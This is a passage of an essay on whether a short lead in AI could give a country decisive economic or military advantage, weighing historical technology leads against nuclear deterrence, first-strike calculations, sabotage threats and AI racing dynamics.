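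China's defeat is evidence against the view that the larger manufacturer always wins. But most Chinese output was cloth, pottery and other goods from hand workshops, which could not easily switch to making steamships. China was also decades behind in the relevant technology, rather than a year or two.

Industry explains less about how Britain gained India. The East India Company won control of Bengal after the Battle of Plassey in 1757, when South Asia made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and Britain about 2%. Much of the company's army was Indian, and the company had conspired with one of the enemy's commanders. Steamships, railways and the telegraph later helped Britain hold and extend its empire.

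Britain's lead achieved much less against countries that were also industrialising. Britain had the world's strongest navy and, for a time, nearly a quarter of world manufacturing, but it could not stop the United States and Germany from passing it in industrial output, which they did without having to defeat it in a war.

### The White House and a second Great Divergence

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. In its 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, the White House Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause another.

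The Council shows that the United States leads in most of what goes into AI. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion for Chinese companies, and the country had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025. But the Council also cites a Microsoft finding that the best model from Israel, the seventh-ranked country, was only 11 months behind the best American one. The use of AI is even less concentrated in the United States, which accounts for only 19% of ChatGPT's traffic.

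The studies the Council collects estimate that AI will raise output by about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. Even the highest figure amounts to less than 4% of extra growth a year. A rival that got the same boost one year later would produce about 4% less than if it had started at the same time. The Council leaves AGI out of its analysis but mentions a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines do all human work and the economy grows by 45% a year. At that speed, a one-year delay would leave a rival with almost a third less output.

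The original Great Divergence mainly separated countries that industrialised from countries that did not. In 1800 income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's, and today it is about 25 times, according to the economics blog ChatGDP. Belgium, Germany and the United States, which adopted the new methods within a few decades, ended up close to Britain or ahead of it. White House economists expect AI to bring gains for "countries that embrace it", according to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), and China is embracing it. A second divergence could therefore leave Mali much further behind without separating the United States from China.

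### German dyes and American sewing machines

After 1870 Germany led in chemicals, and the United States spread the use of machine tools. William Perkin, an English student, discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye in London in 1856. German companies then hired university chemists, built research laboratories and took over the industry. By 1914 they made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes and had led for about 35 years.

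When the British blockade cut off nitrates from Chile in the First World War, Germany's chemical industry made substitutes from nitrogen in the air. Without them, the army would have run short of explosives. Chlorine gas was less useful. Germany first used it on a large scale at Ypres in April 1915 and opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but had too few reserves ready to push through. Britain responded with its own gas five months later.

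The United States meanwhile became the larger industrial power. Jeffrey Ding, who argues that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, credits interchangeable parts. American factories used machine tools to cut parts so accurately that any part would fit any machine of the same model. The method spread from one industry to the next, including sewing machines and bicycles. In The New Bazaar's interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding said that the best American chemistry students went to Germany for their doctorates at the time. But the United States trained far more mechanical engineers, many at new public universities around the country.

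The index of manufacturing per person supports only part of this account. Between 1880 and 1913 it more than tripled in both countries, rising from 38 to 126 in the United States and slightly faster in Germany, from 25 to 85. The United States stayed ahead because it had started ahead and its population almost doubled, while Germany's rose by about half. Ding's account fits the comparison with Britain better, since the British index rose by only a third. The index also covers only manufacturing, while his account is about the productivity of the whole economy.

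Historians have also had trouble ranking Germany and Britain. Broadberry (2007) describes an older view that German manufacturing overtook Britain's before the First World War. Whether it did depends on the measure. Fordham's figures give Germany 17.7% of the world's industrial production in 1913 and Britain 14.0%, but output per person was still about a quarter lower in Germany.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) raises other objections to Ding's theory. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, thinks the theory works mainly in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which technology will transform the whole economy. An investor in 1880 might reasonably have bet on chemistry. Drezner also thinks the theory includes too little politics, since people who lose out when a technology spreads may fight it. The historian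 Victor Seow asks how governments know that a technology has spread, because systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy up close. The same problem applies to AI, where a firm that buys a chatbot subscription and a firm that rebuilds its factory can both count as adopters.

### Japan at 85, 90 or 95%

In the 1980s Japan challenged the United States much as China does today, with strong manufacturing and a lead in important components. The American company Intel sold the first successful DRAM, the standard type of computer memory chip, in 1970. Japanese firms took the lead in the early 1980s by making chips with fewer defects and investing heavily in new factories. By the second half of the decade they supplied about three-quarters of the world's DRAM, and Intel had stopped making it. Japanese companies also dominated much of consumer electronics, including video recorders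 and portable music players.

Many Americans expected this lead to spread. A poll in the late 1980s found that more Americans saw Japan than the Soviet Union as a threat to national security, Ding told ChinaTalk. Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger warned that Japan's economic strength would eventually become military power. The Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara claimed in a 1989 book that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States.

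Japan's lead in memory chips lasted about 16 years, until South Korea overtook it in 1998. Intel did better after it gave up memory, because it concentrated on processors, which were harder to copy and more profitable. Japan remained strong in many of the chemicals and machines that chip factories need, but it never became the world's leading economy.

Ding's explanation is that Japan made excellent electronics but was slow to use computers in the rest of its economy, especially in services. Its education ministry set the software curriculum and concentrated resources in a few elite centres. American universities could design their own courses, and the United States also attracted programmers from abroad. Ding has put Japan's peak at 85%, 90% or 95% of the American level, depending on whether he was measuring income per person or productivity. He accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also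 contributed to the stagnation that followed.

David Kang, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thinks Japan never had much chance because it was too small. In the 1990s it had half as many people as the United States (Kang's figure of 350 million Americans is about 100 million too high), so it would have needed twice the income per person to match the American economy. Kang also blames Japan's failure to reform, which he finds more revealing than any difference in the spread of technology. Japan's economy grew by about 1% a year from 1990 to 2019, and at 3% it would have been almost twice as large by 2019.

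In reply, Ding says that Japan's total output reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65% for China now. The 71% figure overstates Japan's strength. Japan had half of America's population and 85% of its income per person, which implies about 43% of its output. Much of the difference must come from the strong yen, which raised the dollar value of Japanese output. Kang is therefore right that size matters, and China does not have Japan's problem of a small population, since it has about four times as many people as the United States. Ding's doubts about how well computers and software spread through the Chinese economy may still be justified, but Japan's example alone can't support them.

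### How DJI overtook Parrot and 3D Robotics

In 2010 the French company Parrot began selling the AR.Drone, a small camera drone flown with a phone. DJI, founded in Shenzhen in 2006 to make flight controllers, released its first ready-to-fly drone, the Phantom, in January 2013. Parrot's head start was about three years, several times the length of recent leads in AI models, but by 2014 DJI was earning far more from drones than Parrot was.

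DJI's drones were better for filming. The company developed its own flight controller, radio link and gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the camera steady. The first Phantom drone carried a camera from the American company GoPro, but DJI soon replaced it with its own. Shenzhen was full of factories that made motors, batteries and circuit boards for phones and toys, so engineers could quickly get a new part, test it and change it. DJI released four generations of the Phantom in just over three years. Each sold more than the last, which lowered the cost of parts and paid for the next design.

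The main American rival, 3D Robotics, had been founded by Jordi Muñoz and Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*.

3D Robotics published its autopilot software so that hobbyists could improve it, and many did. In 2015 the company launched a drone called the Solo for $1,000. The gimbal cost extra and arrived late, and some early buyers had trouble with satellite navigation. DJI launched the Phantom 3 at about the same time, with a camera and gimbal included, and then cut its prices. 3D Robotics stopped making consumer drones in 2016. GoPro released its own drone that autumn, recalled it within weeks because some lost power in flight, and left the market in 2018. Parrot cut about a third of its drone staff in 2017 and stopped making toy drones in 2019.

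3D Robotics had a Chinese contractor build its Solo drone, so access to Chinese factories was not enough to compete with DJI. DJI had more control over its production and could correct a mistake in the next batch, while a smaller company that ordered too many drones could run out of money. DJI's good flight software also helped, and beginners found its drones easy to fly. 3D Robotics had a large community of unpaid programmers, but their work could not make up for a late gimbal and a higher price.

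The lead in lithium batteries took longer to pass to China. Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion battery in 1991, after researchers in Britain, the United States and Japan had worked out the chemistry. Around the end of that decade, the Chinese-run company ATL licensed a thin battery design from Bell Labs in the United States and found that the batteries swelled after repeated charging. Its engineers solved the problem by changing the electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge inside the battery. Some of them later set up CATL, which by 2017 was the world's largest maker of batteries for electric cars. The Chinese government helped by favouring cars with Chinese batteries in its subsidies.

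The Bell Labs licence and the blueprints for a jet engine both left out something essential. But a battery company can build and test hundreds of small cells cheaply, whereas every jet engine that explodes is a serious loss. Small drones are more like batteries in this respect, and humanoid robots are probably somewhere in between.

### When two years were worth 5%

The dates below are approximate, because leads rarely begin or end in a single year.

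| Leader | Field | Period | Length in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Manufacturing per person | 1800 to about 1905 | over 100 |
| Germany | Synthetic dyes | 1880–1914 | 35 |
| Japan | Memory chips | 1982–1998 | 16 |
| DJI | Civilian drones | since 2014 | 12 so far |
| Parrot | Phone-controlled camera drones | 2010–2013 | 3 |

All of these periods are longer than one or two years, but a lead of a given length is worth more in an economy that grows faster. By Fordham's figures, British industrial output grew about 14-fold between the start of the nineteenth century and the years before the First World War, doubling every 27 years. At that rate, a two-year head start meant only about 5% more output. In Binder's automated economy, where output doubles every year, it would mean four times as much output as a rival. Such an economy would match Britain's 14-fold growth in under four years.

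The follower could also speed up. ChatGDP cites research on 25 technologies in 139 countries, which found that new technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner. The internet reached them about six years after it reached rich ones. But the gap in how heavily countries use a technology once they have it has widened, partly because machines pay off best where wages are high. In the blog's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves an employer in Seattle $15,000 but leaves an employer in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, $48,000 worse off. Wages aren't the only factor, though, since China installs far more robots than the United States even though its workers earn much less.

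In the past, know-how moved with people. Belgium had to wait for someone like Cockerill, and ATL needed chemists who could work out why its batteries swelled. An AI model that could do the same work would let a country put an expert in every factory at once. ChatGDP considers a Nigerian firm that can't run a chemical plant because it lacks engineers. AI might remove that barrier, but the firm would still need capital, reliable electricity and customers.

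Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, ask in their review of Ding's book whether AI might drive its own spread by replacing workers and copying itself. Ding told The New Bazaar in December 2024 that he still expected AI's spread to take decades, even if AI helped to build better AI, because firms would have to reorganise and people would have to supervise the systems. He said this before AI could program a robot dog with almost no human help. His point about reorganisation still holds for factories, but it applies less to the engineering work needed to copy a product.

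Davidson thinks copying will keep pace with invention. If so, AI will help the country that already has factories and suppliers, as Shenzhen's factories and suppliers helped DJI. Kokotajlo thinks copying will fall behind, in which case the leader could pull away, as Britain did from Belgium before 1860 even though Belgium was building the same machines.

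## Nuclear weapons and the limits of any lead

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The American monopoly lasted 49 months, about six times the longest recent estimate of the American lead in AI models. During those years, communists tightened their hold on most of Eastern Europe and came close to winning the civil war in China.

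### Thirteen bombs after two years

The United States dropped two bombs on Japan and then built new ones slowly. The American figures below are official, while the Soviet ones are later estimates.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |

Getting a bomb to Moscow was also difficult. In 1948 the bombs were still stored in pieces, and a team of about 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them, all from one unit in New Mexico. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the bomber force, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew completed it as planned.

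In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin. President Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade the following May. Fear of the bomb had not stopped him from starting the blockade, though it may have discouraged him from shooting down the supply planes.

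American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would probably not have a bomb until mid-1953. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so the American monopoly would probably have ended by about 1951 without it.

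### Why the monopoly did not bring dominance

Some Americans wanted to use the nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947. It also says the only country with nuclear weapons "automatically wins every conflict" if it is willing to use them.

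American officers who studied the question in May 1949 were much less confident. They examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities and estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. They expected the Soviet government to survive and its army to remain able to advance into Western Europe. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million, while the Soviet Union kept nearly three million. Historians later found that many Soviet divisions were well below full strength, but American planners didn't know that.

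The shortage of bombs explains American restraint well up to 1948, but poorly after that. By 1953 the United States had nearly 1,200 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 120 or so, and still did not attack. Politics must have mattered too. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

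Nobody could have promised Truman a quick victory with few losses, so the American nuclear monopoly doesn't show what a government would do if it could count on one. People who expect AI to be decisive think it could provide such a victory.

### Three ways around a second strike

Unlike the Soviet Union in 1947, China and Russia already have nuclear weapons. To disarm either country safely, a leader in AI would have to overcome its secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a first attack. *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs article by Nikita Lalwani and Winter-Levy, describes three ways to do this. The attacker could find and destroy every weapon at once, including those on submarines and trucks, disrupt the command networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

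Aschenbrenner claims that an AI lead would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", a phrase Amadori and colleagues quote. He bases this partly on missile defence, with better sensors and thousands of robot-built interceptors for every enemy missile. The robot factories would take years to build, so this approach would require either a long lead or very fast industrial growth.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a lead in AI could undermine deterrence even without robots. In his view, nuclear deterrence has held because defeating a missile costs more than building one. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the side with the better AI could afford to build more interceptors than its rival has missiles. He thinks AI could make military hardware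 about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

But the interceptor in his example becomes a hundred times cheaper. If it became only ten times cheaper, it would cost $1 million, the same as the missile. The defender would then still spend more than the attacker if it needed two interceptors for each missile or had to shoot at decoys.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. At the two American rocket companies Pimpale examines, research, sales and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that for free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale gives some reason to think part of this is possible. A device satellites use to find their orientation can sell for over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand, because the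 price includes so much design and testing.

He also imagines satellites and underwater drones that track submarines, and missiles accurate enough for small warheads to destroy silos. He thinks less fallout could reduce deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order one. That estimate excludes deaths from retaliation, and a single surviving submarine could kill millions.

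### One missed submarine

An attacker would have to find nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at the same moment. Winter-Levy says a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads and hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and the noise of shipping hides the faint sounds of submarines. Some submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters, but it could never be sure of destroying them all.

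*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would be worth the risk. Let π be the chance that it destroys every enemy weapon, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attack itself. The prize for winning must then be worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose the rival has 100 submarines and launchers, retaliation would cost the attacker 100 units, and the attack itself costs one.

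| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 (π) | Minimum value of the prize (V*) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 176 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 12 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2 |

If the chance of destroying each target is 99%, the attacker would have to gain more from a successful strike than it would lose in a retaliation. At 99.99%, even a small gain would be enough. Better AI could therefore make a large difference when the chance per target is already high, but the rival can respond by adding targets. With 200 targets and a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all (π) falls to 13%. This calculation assumes that the outcome for each target is independent, but one unexpected trick could save dozens of launchers, and one breakthrough could expose them all.

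Nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's whole arsenal, so a president would have to take the value of π on trust. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), political scientist James Fearon similarly argues that AI can learn to run an air traffic system from experience, but a first strike would happen only once. He also argues that some information is unavailable. For example, if a general chooses a route by flipping a coin in private, no computer can know the result in advance.

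Strategists disagree about whether a first strike must destroy an enemy's entire nuclear arsenal to be worthwhile. Most academics think destroying 90% of an arsenal is pointless, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. The US government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If a future government accepted that reasoning, AI could make a first strike tempting well before it could make the attacker safe from retaliation.

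### Chicken wire against satellites

The follower can make an attack much harder without matching the leader's AI. It can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers and play recordings of submarines underwater. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could improve such deception and so help preserve deterrence.

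Missile defence has a similar problem, because decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop weapons delivered by other means, such as Russia's long-range nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled in by land.

The risk to nuclear command networks is harder to judge, because outsiders know little about their weaknesses and AI is already good at finding software flaws. Still, a cyberattack would probably delay retaliation rather than prevent it. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead.

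The sceptics' case is weakest if AI improves very quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. A country can put up netting in weeks, but it can't redesign its submarines in the few months that an intelligence explosion might take. Winter-Levy accepts that states could go through vulnerable periods if AI improves faster than they adapt.

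How much warning the follower gets also depends on how the leader uses its AI. Thousands of new interceptors or ocean sensors would take years to build and would be easy to see. But if the leader used a new model to search satellite images it already had, the follower might notice nothing. For a lead of eight months, better analysis of existing intelligence is therefore a more plausible threat than a missile shield, though it would still have to locate nearly all of the follower's nuclear weapons.

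### Why a follower might act first

A follower that expects to become helpless has a reason to act while it still can. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* bases this argument on a theory Fearon published in 1995. War is wasteful, so two rational states should prefer a bargain that reflects their strength. But a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to honour the bargain later.

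Suppose two states are disputing something worth 100. The follower has an even chance of winning a war now and would lose 20 in the fighting either way, so it can expect 30 from going to war. If the leader's AI will cut the follower's chances to one in ten next year, waiting is worth only about 10. The leader would be willing to promise the follower 40 to avoid a war today, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had the better weapons.

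Nuclear weapons change the result, because fighting stops being worthwhile once the follower's losses from the war exceed 40. *Strategic Preemption* objects that the AGI race has no equivalent of a second strike, because the first country to control AGI would dominate the other completely. That assumes AGI would defeat the follower's nuclear weapons, which is the point in dispute. But a government that believed the argument might still act on it.

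In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons to doubt that a government would start a preventive war against a rival in AI. Many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme, and bombing a nuclear power to stop research would be extremely dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to prevent a shift in the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war would be most likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. They also worry that the race could turn a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, into a war.

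Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the Perry World House volume that the United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ways of avoiding nuclear war. With AI, the balance could change in weeks or months, or governments could believe that it had.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A follower could also try to slow the leader down without starting a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to threaten each other's AI projects, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt its training runs covertly or, if that failed, damage its data centres. Knowing this, no country would try. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents this as a description of deterrence that may soon exist, not as a call for attacks.

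Sabotage can erase a short lead more easily than a long one. A three-month delay would wipe out a three-month lead but leave five months of an eight-month lead, so the saboteur would have to succeed repeatedly to erase the longer one. Pimpale points out that the saboteur would also have to act early, because a model that has finished training doesn't need another training run.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that such a threat can work only if there is a clear limit that outsiders can monitor, the ability and will to punish anyone who crosses it, and a punishment large enough to matter. AI research has no obvious limit of this kind. Outsiders can see a missile test, but they may not be able to tell when a laboratory has found a better algorithm.

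Mazarr, a RAND researcher, raises other objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons, and that a country might race ahead in the hope of becoming too strong to attack. His most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first on uncertain evidence.

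Mazarr would rather have both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their data centres and other infrastructure harder to disable. This approach is safer if AI improves in many small steps, as he expects. If one country suddenly pulled far ahead, a promise not to interfere would be worth little to the other.

### Whether racing makes war more likely

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a race would weaken nuclear stability even if nobody gained a decisive advantage. Each country would have more reason to fear for its weapons and keep them ready to launch, and leaders would have less time to check whether an alarm was false. A race would also leave less time to negotiate safeguards.

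They describe the race as a game in which each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Because of the dangers, they lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1. Racing is still the better choice whatever the other side does, since a country gets 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't race, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. The danger alone would change this only if it made a mutual race worse than being left behind.

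If the prize for winning alone were worth 2 instead of 4, neither country would want to race as long as it trusted the other not to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the size of the prize, because a country might need to be many stages ahead in AI, rather than one, to dominate a rival. The evidence that nuclear deterrence would survive a short lead is therefore also an argument against racing.

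It isn't clear that both countries are racing in this sense. Rendall and his coauthors find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they point out that the United States has allowed some sales of powerful AI chips to China. They fear that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

### What deterrence leaves open

In a 2025 commentary for LawAI, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and that everyone is in danger, whoever wins, if AGI undermines it. The first claim is right about conquest. As Fearon argues, invading a country that could still wipe out a few of the invader's cities would be very risky, however good the invader's drone swarms were. A million drones or a tenfold lead in industry would not remove that danger unless they could also stop the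 retaliation.

But a country can lose a great deal without being conquered. The Soviet Union had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, after decades of falling behind economically. A leading country whose factories grew much faster could take over export markets, attract its rival's allies and control the supply of important machines. A threat of nuclear war over any one of these losses would hardly be believable.

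Coercion works less well when it threatens a government's survival. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still can't make the North give way on the issues it cares about most. In such disputes, he argues, willingness to risk nuclear war matters more than wealth. A country with an economic lead might therefore win many small concessions but not a surrender.

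Nuclear weapons are also a poor defence against limited attacks. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* cites Ukraine's strikes deep inside Russia, Iran's attacks on Israel, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones hidden in trucks to destroy Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. It did this without a frontier model, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But Russia still had its submarines and missiles, and similar attacks on those would be far more dangerous.

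The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recommends that people studying AI return to the Cold War idea of the "stability-instability paradox". If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight a small conventional war. Better drones could decide such a war, for example over an island or a stretch of sea, as long as both governments kept it small.

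Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The others can't threaten nuclear retaliation themselves, so a country with a lead in drones and robots could conquer some of them unless a nuclear-armed ally were willing to risk its own cities to defend them.
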